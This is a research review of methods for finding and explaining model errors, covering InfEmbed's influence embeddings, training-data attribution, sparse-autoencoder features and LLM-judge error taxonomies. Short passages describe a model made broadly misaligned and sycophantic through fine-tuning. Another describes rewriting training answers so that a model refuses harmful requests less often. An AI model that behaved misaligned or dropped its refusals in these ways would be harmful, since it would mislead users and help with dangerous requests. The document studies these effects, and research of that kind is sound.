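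*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) tries to group errors by cause. Other researchers call a group coherent if one description fits its members. This paper requires the errors to be "wrong for the same reason" and looks for that reason in the training data. Its method, InfEmbed, groups two errors together if the same training examples helped or harmed the model on both.

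### How InfEmbed works

InfEmbed uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test input would change if a training example had a different weight. Training seeks parameters θ that minimize the average loss on N training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) gives how fast the loss on an input z rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters, and so how much changing them would raise that loss.

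Giving a training example z′ a little extra weight ε moves the best parameters by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z′). Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, which changes the loss on a test input z by about 1/N times

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z′ helps the model on z if this influence is positive, since removing z′ would raise the loss, and hurts it if the influence is negative. For example, in a model with one parameter, a training gradient of −6, a test gradient of 2 and a curvature of 4 give an influence of −6 × 2 / 4 = −3. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one should lower the test loss by about 0.003.

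The Hessian is too large to compute for most neural networks. In one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues used only the last layers of a small image classifier, but these have 8.9 million parameters, so the matrix would have about 79 trillion entries. They therefore approximate its inverse with 100 directions in parameter space:

H⁻¹ ≈ M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ

The columns of M are the directions, and λ contains the curvature along each. Splitting λ⁻¹ into two equal factors gives every input an influence embedding of 100 numbers:

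μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

The influence of z′ on z is then approximately the inner product μ(z′) · μ(z), found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. The estimated influence of z′ on two test errors a and b differs by μ(z′) · (μ(a) − μ(b)), which can't exceed the length of μ(z′) times the distance between the two errors' embeddings. If the embeddings are close together, every training example has nearly the same estimated influence on both errors. InfEmbed finds such errors with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each input to the nearest of K centres and moves each centre to the average of its members.

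To explain why a model performs poorly on a group, InfEmbed sums the embeddings of the group's members and takes the inner product of this sum with each training example's embedding. The training examples with the most negative inner products are called slice opponents, and are estimated to hurt the model's performance on the group the most.

The mathematics also shows what kind of groups to expect. If only the classifier's last layer counts, the similarity of two inputs' gradients is

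(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

Here x is the input's embedding in that layer, p contains the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the post office machine reads two 1s as 7s, each with 90% confidence. For each, y − p is 0.9 for "one" and −0.9 for "seven", so the first factor is 1.62. If the machine instead reads one of them correctly with 90% confidence, the factor falls to 0.18. Errors therefore tend to be grouped with errors that have the same label and the same wrong prediction, and separated from similar inputs that the model got right. This kind of selection could make a detector look weak in snow when it wasn't.

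### Benchmarks and case studies

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on the 1,235 settings in which Domino's developers had planted weak slices. The table gives the share of a group's top ten members that belonged to the planted slice, with InfEmbed first and Domino second.

| | Rare | Correlated | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 65% / 40% | 55% / 45% | 67% / 60% |
| Medical images | 57% / 39% | 62% / 60% | 73% / 58% |
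| Brain recordings | 64% / 60% | 65% / 55% | 81% / 90% |

InfEmbed outperformed Domino in every setting except brain recordings with noisy labels. On rare and noisy slices, InfEmbed averaged 67% and Domino 53%, weighted by the number of settings. The true gap may be smaller, because Domino's developers had reported 64% for such slices.

On the images of coloured shapes from Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot. But 15% of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, against 7% of PlaneSpot's. InfEmbed's advantage here is doubtful, because PlaneSpot's developers had reported that it found 88% of the weaknesses with 2% false discoveries, and Wang and colleagues used only some of the benchmark's features.

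A case study on hand X-rays planted a shortcut in a classifier that sorts patients into five age groups. It added a marker to every training image of the "mid-puberty" group and left the test images alone. The study tried three markers: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For each marker, a search for groups of at least 25 test images with an accuracy of 40% or less found two. The less accurate group consisted of mid-puberty patients, and about 80% of its slice opponents were training images with the marker.

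This is a useful clue, because training images from a patient's own age group should normally help. But every mid-puberty training image had the marker, so the 80% is also the share of opponents from that age group. A user would have to look at those images and notice the marker, which is harder when it is a blurred background than when it is a tag. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method identifies harmful training examples but the user must still work out which of their features did the harm. The test data must also contain the kind of error the user is looking for.

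Two groups of errors from an ImageNet classifier show how much is left to interpretation. In one, the model mostly mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, and the opponents were training images labelled "horned viper". Wang and colleagues describe these as hard examples of a similar class. But at least one ImageNet photograph labelled "horned viper" shows a sidewinder, and if many training images are mislabelled this way, the remedy is to correct their labels. The other group combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. All the opponents Wang and colleagues examined contained a clock hand, which they think the model confuses with a snake, so errors that look unrelated may share a cause. Editing out the clock hands, or removing the opponents and retraining, would test this explanation.

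On news articles, listing the errors by label and prediction might have produced much the same groups as InfEmbed. The classifier sorted articles into four subjects, so only 12 kinds of confusion were possible. It made 475 errors on 7,600 articles, and InfEmbed put about 440 of these errors in nine groups with a combined accuracy of 3%. In one group, all 45 articles were about business and the classifier had labelled all of them "world". Wang and colleagues suggest that it may label any article with a country name as world news, but they don't report how often it correctly classified business articles that name a country.

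### What influence estimates measure

The estimates used to form these groups are disputed. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared such estimates with the effects of retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates measure something other than the effect of retraining. They traced the mismatch to five sources, three of which account for most of it. First, retraining from a new random start can lead to a different solution, whereas an influence estimate describes changes near the existing one. Second, researchers add a "damping" term to make the Hessian invertible, and this term in effect penalises moving far from the existing parameters.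 Third, developers often stop training early, so retraining without an example also shows the effect of training for longer. The other two sources, errors in the linear approximation and in the numerical solution, were usually at least ten times smaller.

The estimates agreed much better with what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, which describes the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's parameters and other predictions close to what they were. They argue that this is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) finds that the estimates predict the effect of a short period of further training on reweighted data, but become less accurate as training continues. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) reinterprets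 influence functions as describing how a dataset affects the range of models that repeated training runs could produce.

These replies defend influence functions as a measure of something narrower, which also weakens InfEmbed's definition of a shared cause. If two errors are in the same group, small changes to the weights of the same training examples should affect both in similar ways, but a model trained without those examples might still have made both errors.

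### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Heat maps, a more familiar way to explain an image classifier's decision, colour the parts of an image according to how much each seems to have contributed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations reveal a shortcut to a user who has no particular shortcut in mind. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, using the same three kinds of marker as in the InfEmbed case study. They counted a model as having learned the shortcut if adding the marker to an image of another class switched its answer to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

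The results below show how similar the heat maps were for hand X-rays with a hospital tag. Identical heat maps score 1, and two random images score close to 0. The first three methods are plain gradients and two refinements of them, and the last is guided backpropagation.

| Comparison | First three methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
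| Sound model on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against sound model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The maps can confirm a suspicion that the model relies on a visible tag, since they highlight the tag when it does. But they also highlight the tag considerably when the model ignores it, so they can produce false positives. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

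The last row represents a user who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this user no clear warning. The conclusion is convincing for guided backpropagation, whose maps were nearly the same for both models. The other methods' maps differed considerably, but maps from two sound models trained separately might have differed just as much, and the main results don't include that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. But a measurable difference between two maps helps a user only if it suggests what is wrong, and an untagged image has no tag for a map to highlight.

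Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, told |
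|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants tended to reject the shortcut model only if they knew about the possible shortcuts and saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature named in advance. Among uninformed participants, heat maps and concept scores lowered the shortcut model's rating by a point without lowering the sound model's, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. Influential training images lowered both models' ratings by a point, so they didn't help these participants tell the two apart. InfEmbed may have the same problem, because it also ends by showing people training images. It chooses those images for a whole group of errors, which may make a common feature easier to see, but Wang and colleagues didn't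 test this with users.

### Tracing a language model's answers to its training text

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly on most tasks. One reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

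The method works better when a few training examples are known to have taught a specific error. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in a model's training data, such as that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada, then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered entity and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often than it did when simpler baselines chose the examples to remove. Removing examples and retraining tests the explanation directly, although real errors seldom come from so few examples.

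*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used invented facts to study what makes attribution fail. Repeated statements of a fact and similar but irrelevant texts both made attribution worse. Repetition is a basic problem for any method that estimates the effect of removing one example, because if 50 documents contain the same mistake, removing any one of them changes little. Averaging scores over a whole document also diluted the evidence, which was concentrated in a small part of the document.

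In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked attributions for language models they had trained from scratch, one on a full collection of texts and another on the same texts without the sentences that should teach a certain fact or grammatical pattern. They used only test cases that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong, then examined which sentences influence functions ranked highest. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both entities involved, such as Paris and France.

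Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one of the two entities. The retraining also showed how hard it is to find where a model learned something. The full Wikipedia model correctly answered roughly 660 of the 3,221 questions about facts that its training data supported. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities, but the filtered model failed on only 261 of those 660. Sindlinger and colleagues studied correct answers, but false beliefs may be just as hard to trace to individual sentences.

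Results for broader behaviour are mixed. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the fine-tuning examples that influence functions ranked as most helpful for teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. They retrained the model after either deleting those examples or rewriting their answers to discourage refusal, and repeated both procedures with randomly chosen examples. With the original data, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

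| HarmBench score after retraining | Highest-ranked examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the highest-ranked examples did not lower the score more than deleting random ones, although it should have if the highest-ranked ones had taught the model to refuse. Rewriting them had a much larger effect than rewriting random examples, so the ranking does identify useful examples to rewrite. But rewriting also gives the model something new to learn, so its effect doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour.

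*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that removing sentences chosen by influence functions lowered a model's accuracy more than removing matched random sentences, for all 15 grammatical phenomena and in all five models tested. Influence functions can evidently find training text that affects accuracy, but retraining is needed to check whether they have done so for a particular error.

### Explanations from a model's internal features

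Another approach is to look for the cause inside the trained model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features correspond to recognisable subjects or styles. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates which training examples strengthen such a feature, instead of which ones affect a single test answer. A simple approximation worked about as well as standard influence functions and was more than ten times faster.

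At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health advice. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. Testing each of about two million features separately would have been too expensive, so they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if a feature returned to its average level:

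estimated effect = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's internal state, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss. The effect is large only if the feature is unusually active and the answer is sensitive to it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose the 100 features whose effects differed most between bad and good answers and tested each by strengthening or suppressing it while the model wrote new answers.

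Suppressing many of these features made the misaligned model behave better, which is direct evidence that its behaviour depended on them. The most striking feature was associated with outrage and extreme rhetoric. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53%, and it also made a model more likely to endorse users' beliefs inappropriately. These increases show that the feature can produce bad behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it caused the original answers, because almost any model pushed towards violent rhetoric would look misaligned.

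For ordinary wrong answers, the evidence is much less encouraging. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) examined two small Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets. The features predicted errors fairly well. A classifier based on them rated a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one about 72% of the time. But many features mainly tracked properties such as the prompt's format or the letter of the correct option. The researchers filtered those out, then changed the remaining features one at a time.

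In 41,280 such interventions on the question or the answer options, the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one 35 times and from the right answer to a wrong one 36 times. The chosen features corrected a larger share of wrong answers than random features did (0.19% versus 0.06%), so they had some influence on the model's choices. But a developer who knew only how well the features predicted errors would have greatly overestimated how much they explained. Since Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, they could also have missed errors that depend on several features together.

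## Language-model errors classified by another language model

Influence functions and sparse autoencoders require access to a model's parameters, which the companies behind the strongest language models don't publish. But anyone can read the models' answers. An image classifier that mistakes a wall clock for a sundial outputs only the name of a class, whereas a language model usually writes out its working, so a reader can often find where it went wrong.

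Free text also allows more kinds of mistakes. If a model's answer about a drug dose is marked wrong, the model may have misread the question, made an arithmetic error or not known the drug, or the answer key may be wrong. The dose alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Few teams have time to read thousands of answers closely, so researchers increasingly use a model judge, a second language model that grades or classifies the first model's output.

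### One wrong answer, step by step

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind, called ErrorMap, that works on any dataset. A judge analyses each wrong answer separately, and ErrorMap then sorts the results into a hierarchy of categories.

Suppose a test contains this question: "A bakery makes three trays of 20 rolls and charges 50 cents a roll. A fifth of the rolls go unsold. How much money does the bakery take in?" The right answer is $24. A model writes, "3 trays of 20 make 60 rolls. A fifth of 60 is 12, so the bakery sells 12 rolls. 12 × $0.50 = $5."

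The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the wrong answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It identifies the steps a solution needs, then checks the wrong answer against each step and quotes the relevant words.

| Required step | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count the rolls (60) | Correct | "3 trays of 20 make 60 rolls" |
| Find how many were sold (48) | Incorrect | "so the bakery sells 12 rolls" |
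| Multiply by the price | Incorrect | "12 × $0.50 = $5" |

The judge then identifies the first major error that led to the wrong answer, here in the second step. It writes a short summary and a title, such as "Takes unsold share as sold". If it finds no error, for example because the answer key is wrong, it can leave these fields empty.

Only the titles go on to the next stage. A language model reads them in batches of up to 500, along with how often each occurred, and proposes at most 25 categories. It revises the categories as more batches arrive and reviews the final list. It then assigns every title to one category, 50 titles at a time. The process can repeat within each category, down to a third layer.

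The bakery error's category therefore depends on the few words the judge uses to describe it. "Takes unsold share as sold" might go under misread instructions or under faulty logic. If the judge had written "Wrong number of rolls sold", the same error could have become a counting error. The slip in the multiplication doesn't appear in any count.

### Seventeen categories from 83 models

To build a general taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, 7,049 errors in total. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories. The table shows the eight with the highest published percentages, and their shares on three benchmarks known to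 be difficult (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH).

| Category | All datasets | Three difficult benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | under 1% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% | under 1% |
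| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |

According to Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, about 44% of the errors on the difficult benchmarks had little to do with reasoning. Half of these were computation errors, a category whose definition includes faulty derivations. If computation errors count as failures of reasoning, the figure falls to 22%.

One of the paper's examples of a computation error looks more like a conceptual mistake. A model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space, and it answered 166 when the correct answer was 48. The judge attributed the error to wrongly using the formula for planes in general position, which applies when no two planes are parallel, no three share a line and no four share a point. But for nine planes that formula gives 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130, so using it can't fully explain the answer.

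The models the paper compares by name, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations older than the leading models of late 2026. The percentages may be quite different for newer models.

### What the 7,049 errors represent

The sample is random within each pairing of model and dataset, but the datasets were selected from public benchmarks. Fourteen of the 35 datasets are parts of a single benchmark for calling software functions, and another eight are medical. There is no evidence that people use language models in these proportions.

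Sampling a fixed fraction of failures also gives more weight to models that fail more often. If one model gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong and another gets 100 wrong, a 10% sample includes 60 errors from the first and 10 from the second. This weighting is right for describing all the recorded failures together, but the taxonomy then mostly describes the errors of weak models, which few people would choose to use.

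Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many tasks in which a model gives only a label, because a judge can't diagnose reasoning that isn't written down. For tasks with graded scores, they seem to have counted an answer as a failure if it scored below 70% of the maximum (the paper prints "0.7%"). An otherwise good answer that leaves out some details can therefore count as a failure, which may be one reason missing elements rank so high. The final list also omits rare and uninformative categories, which held about 300 errors.

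The ranking of the categories is uncertain. The paper's main list, meant to run from most to least common, begins with logical reasoning errors, but they are third in its table of percentages, at 9.1%. That would be 641 of the 7,049 errors, yet the paper counts 947 logical reasoning errors on the three difficult benchmarks alone. Unless those come from a separate run, the percentages aren't shares of the pooled errors. They may be averages across datasets, in which case the most common type of error depends on whether each error or each dataset gets equal weight.

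### What the validation tests

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that 95.2% of the errors fit one of the 17 categories in ErrorAtlas. But the categories came from these same errors, and broad categories can fit most errors without distinguishing between different kinds.

The accuracy check used a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, which was shown a sample of errors, each with its assigned category and another category picked at random. It preferred the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because most random alternatives are easy to reject, such as "inappropriate refusal" for the bakery answer.

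If each error had three plausible categories and the classifier chose one of them at random, it would find the best category only a third of the time but still score about 94%. The random alternative would be one of the other two plausible categories in 2 of 16 cases, and Qwen, having to guess, would pick the assigned category in half of those. It would pick the assigned category in all of the other 14 cases, for a total score of 14/16 + 1/16.

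Qwen also accepted 89% of the individual analyses behind ErrorAtlas. But an analysis can be convincing and still wrong, as one published example shows. A question about a speech by Stalin on Russia's historical defeats asked which later foreign policy decision it best supported. The reference answer was the creation of the Warsaw Pact. DeepSeek-V3 discussed the pact but rejected it and chose the launch of Sputnik. The judge wrongly wrote that DeepSeek-V3 never mentioned the pact, and treated this as evidence that it had missed the point of the passage.

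Another check compared ErrorMap with a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, which attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution. But two analyses can report similar shares while putting individual errors in different categories. In Beesetty's study of mathematics errors, the judge and native speakers reviewed the same 85 wrong answers from the main rounds of the test. The judge put 56% of them in the category of interest and the speakers put 48% there, but their chance-corrected agreement on individual answers was only 0.18.

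To check ErrorMap, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, ran the analysis again and compared 100 pairs of error titles by hand. In 75 pairs, the titles overlapped or differed only in how specific they were. In the other 25, they described different errors. The wrong answers hadn't changed, so about a quarter of the diagnoses depended on the wording of the instructions or on chance variation between runs.

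None of these checks tests whether the named error caused the wrong answer. For the bakery question, a test could replace "sells 12 rolls" with "sells 48 rolls" and let the model finish. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026), a judge replaces the first substantive error, and the original model continues from there, seeing only the problem and the repaired text. The test needs controls because a model might succeed on a second attempt without any repair. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) applies a similar method to factual questions. As controls, it also replaces the error with a different wrong answer and asks the question again from scratch.

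### How the first-error rule shapes the shares

Stopping at the first error is reasonable because everything after it may depend on it, so later mistakes provide limited extra information, as Han, Wang and colleagues argue in *Cliff* (2026). But the rule makes the types of error that tend to happen early look more common relative to those that tend to happen late. A model has to interpret a question before it can calculate, and it usually converts units and formats its answer last.

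Suppose a model misreads 20% of questions and, independently, miscalculates on 20%. Out of 100 questions, it will get about 36 wrong. The rule attributes 20 of these to misreading and 16 to calculation, although the model is equally prone to both. If its developers then halve the misreadings, the number of errors attributed to calculation will rise from 16 to 18, and their share of all errors from 44% to 64%, even though the model's arithmetic hasn't changed.

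Classifying only the first error in each solution complicates comparisons between weak and strong models. On olympiad physics problems, *PhysElite* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 made its first error at step 2.5 on average, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed at the first step in 97% of cases. A taxonomy of first errors would contain almost no information about how the smaller model handles later steps.

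A first error may also be harmless, because models sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. *InT* (2026) therefore instructs the judge to find the first critical error, which must disrupt the reasoning and remain uncorrected. ErrorMap similarly asks for a major error that led to the wrong answer. These rules are more sensible than taking the earliest false statement, but they require the judge to decide what caused the wrong answer, which is what the analysis is supposed to establish.

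### How well judges find and name errors

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) avoided that causal judgement by asking only for the earliest false step. They studied solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Even experts found the task hard. In a pilot with 18 solutions, pairs of annotators chose the same step 43% of the time and were within one step of each other 64% of the time. Annotators in the pilot also labelled the type of error, but about three quarters of the labels fell into two categories, and the researchers dropped the question.

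Eight language models then looked for the first error in 107 flawed solutions. On average, they named the exact step in 26% of cases when they weren't given the correct answer and 38% when they were. Having the answer reduced the share of errors they missed from 38% to 17% but raised the share they placed too late from 21% to 35%, perhaps because they worked backwards from the wrong conclusion. ErrorMap's judge normally has a correct answer too, so it could also tend to pick late steps, which would partly offset the first-error rule's bias toward early ones.

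Han and colleagues report better results for mathematics. They had people mark the first mistake in 50 wrong solutions to competition problems. The strongest judge, which they don't name, came within one sentence of the human's choice in 82% of cases, while two weaker models did so in 68% and 39%. This is an easier test than naming the exact step, and the physics questions were probably harder to check. Several weak models among the eight physics judges also lowered the average.

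Both papers give reasons to worry about faulty answer keys. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed to be incorrect or physically unsound. Han and colleagues deliberately gave their judges a wrong reference solution and measured how accurately they could still tell right solutions from wrong ones. The strongest judge's accuracy fell from 91% to 81%, and the two weaker judges' accuracy fell from 88% to 60% and from 86% to 51%.

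A judge can also solve a problem correctly and still misdiagnose someone else's attempt at it. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a tutor based on GPT-4 that found the right answer but placed the first error in another solution at step 5, while a person had marked step 2.

Naming the type of error is harder than recognising that an answer is wrong. In Beesetty's study, agreement between the language-model judge and native speakers was 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but 0.09 on whether the model had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Two groups of speakers mostly agreed with each other on this category, so the category wasn't the problem. Beesetty then gave the same judge the instructions written for the speakers, including their narrower definition and example. Its agreement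 with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the answers that both found clear enough to label. The better prompt fixed most of the problem, but only labelling by people had shown that one was needed.

The comparison also exposed a translation error that the judge had treated as a failure of reasoning. One problem asked what percentage of some puppies had spots, and its Bengali and Chinese versions left out that one man's 702 puppies were spotted. The translations implied an answer of 11%, but the answer key still gave 89%, and all 12 models scored zero on them. Of the 32 answers that people reviewed, the judge reported in 27 that the model had identified a detail and then dropped or misused it. The two groups of speakers reported this in four and eight.

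People don't always agree on error types either. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, annotators' agreement on 13 error types was only 0.41, partly because the guidelines were open to interpretation. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people agreed almost perfectly (0.91), but two passes by model judges gave the same label only 71% of the time. The judges agreed on 90% of the answers with no failure and at most 39% of those in the three subtlest categories.

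The choice of judge can change the results as much as the choice of prompt. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used three judges to look for solutions that reached an answer without using the skill the problem was meant to test. Judges from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. A developer who switched judges could easily mistake this difference for a change in the model under study.

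Some results are more favourable, though they come from small samples. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge model checked 42 agent runs for 17 kinds of error and agreed with people on 88% of labels, slightly more than two people agreed with each other. If most kinds of error are absent from most runs, much of this agreement could be due to chance. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) calls its judge reliable at identifying why a plan for a programming problem is wrong, with 71% agreement. The published percentages imply agreement on five of seven plans.

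### Grouping by what the question demands

An alternative is to group the questions by the abilities they require, without using the model's answers. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps. A language model writes a short description of the ability each question tests, such as "computing revenue after subtracting unsold stock" for the bakery question. A second model turns the descriptions into embeddings. A clustering algorithm then divides the questions into groups, and each group into smaller ones, until each group contains a single question. Finally, a language model names each group by summarising the descriptions inside it.

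Each group includes questions the model answered correctly as well as those it got wrong, so EvalTree can calculate the group's accuracy. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

EvalTree reports a group as a weakness if a binomial test shows that the model's accuracy on it is significantly below a threshold chosen by the user. For example, if the threshold is 60% and the model gets 20 of 50 questions right, the test calculates the probability that a model with 60% accuracy would get 20 or fewer right. This is well under 1%, so the group meets the condition. All its sufficiently large subgroups must meet it too, which prevents EvalTree from reporting "algebra" when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. EvalTree does not correct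 for the number of groups tested, so some weaknesses could be due to chance. But when Zeng and colleagues assigned new questions to the groups, accuracy on those in the weak groups was also generally below the threshold.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues object that a model can fail a question for reasons unrelated to what the question tests. The bakery answer would count against a group about revenue or fractions, although the model correctly found a fifth of 60 and only misread what the result stood for. This criticism is fair, but they also claim that success on a question proves competence, which is wrong. For example, a model can find the root of an equation by repeatedly narrowing an interval, without doing any of the analysis the problem was supposed to test.

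A model's low score on a group of questions can also reflect a problem with the grading. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a group of questions on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the questions were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

EvalTree's main advantage is that it gives error rates, whereas ErrorAtlas gives only shares of errors. ErrorMap can support fair comparisons when two models answer the same questions, because the counts then have a common denominator. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 1.5 this way and found that Pro, the stronger one, made considerably fewer computation errors than Flash. For a single model, it would make sense to use EvalTree to find the weak groups first and then have a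 judge examine both the failures and the successes in each.

### Whether the categories help to improve a model

If a taxonomy identifies real weaknesses, training the model on them should improve it. Zeng and colleagues tested this by generating extra training questions aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as with the same number of questions generated from a general description of the benchmark. This is good evidence that the groups help in choosing training data, although it doesn't explain why the model was weak on them.

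Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, use categories of errors to revise a model's prompt. They run the model five times on a set of practice problems and have GPT-4.1 find the earliest mistake in each failed attempt. GPT-4.1 then sorts the failures into categories, six failures at a time, reusing existing categories where possible. They drop any category that occurs in only one problem and keep the ten with the most failures. GPT-4.1 writes advice on avoiding each type of error, with a wrong and a right example, and they add this advice to the prompt.

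The table compares the results with a basic prompt and two established methods for improving prompts, averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logic.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 67.2% | 77.2% |
| GEPA | 67.7% | 75.9% |
| Taxonomy-guided | 69.1% | 77.5% |

The taxonomy-guided method also used about a third as much text during optimisation as GEPA, which used less than the other alternative. So the procedure works, but this doesn't show that the categories are correct, because advice to check every calculation could help a model whose errors had some other cause.

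Singh and colleagues tested what the taxonomy contributes by removing or changing parts of the method and measuring accuracy on the practice problems for AIME, a mathematics competition, and FOLIO, a test of logic.

| | AIME | FOLIO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 52.4% | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Advice from ten failed attempts, no taxonomy | 53.4% | 77.1% | 65.3% |
| Category descriptions without advice | 52.5% | 78.3% | 65.4% |
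| Taxonomy with short advice | 52.2% | 76.6% | 64.4% |
| Full method | 53.7% | 79.5% | 66.6% |

The prompt still achieved about two thirds of the improvement without any taxonomy. The taxonomy added 2.4 points on FOLIO but only 0.3 on AIME, which is within the margin of error. Shortening the advice hurt performance more than removing the taxonomy did, so detailed explanations and worked examples seem to provide much of the benefit.

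Measuring accuracy on the problems that supplied the errors is also risky, because the prompt may contain their answers. One example in the published AIME prompt gives 378 as the correct answer to a geometry problem that probably came from the 90 practice problems. A single leaked answer could raise accuracy on those problems by up to 1.1 percentage points, and the full method's total gain on them was 1.4 points. Such a leak would not affect the gains on the separate test problems.

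Singh and colleagues also counted failures by category before and after the change. All but one of the most common categories shrank, which they take as evidence that the advice reduced the errors it targeted. But any prompt that makes a model more accurate will shrink most categories. A stronger test would be to give the model advice on a random half of the categories and check whether those shrank more than the others.

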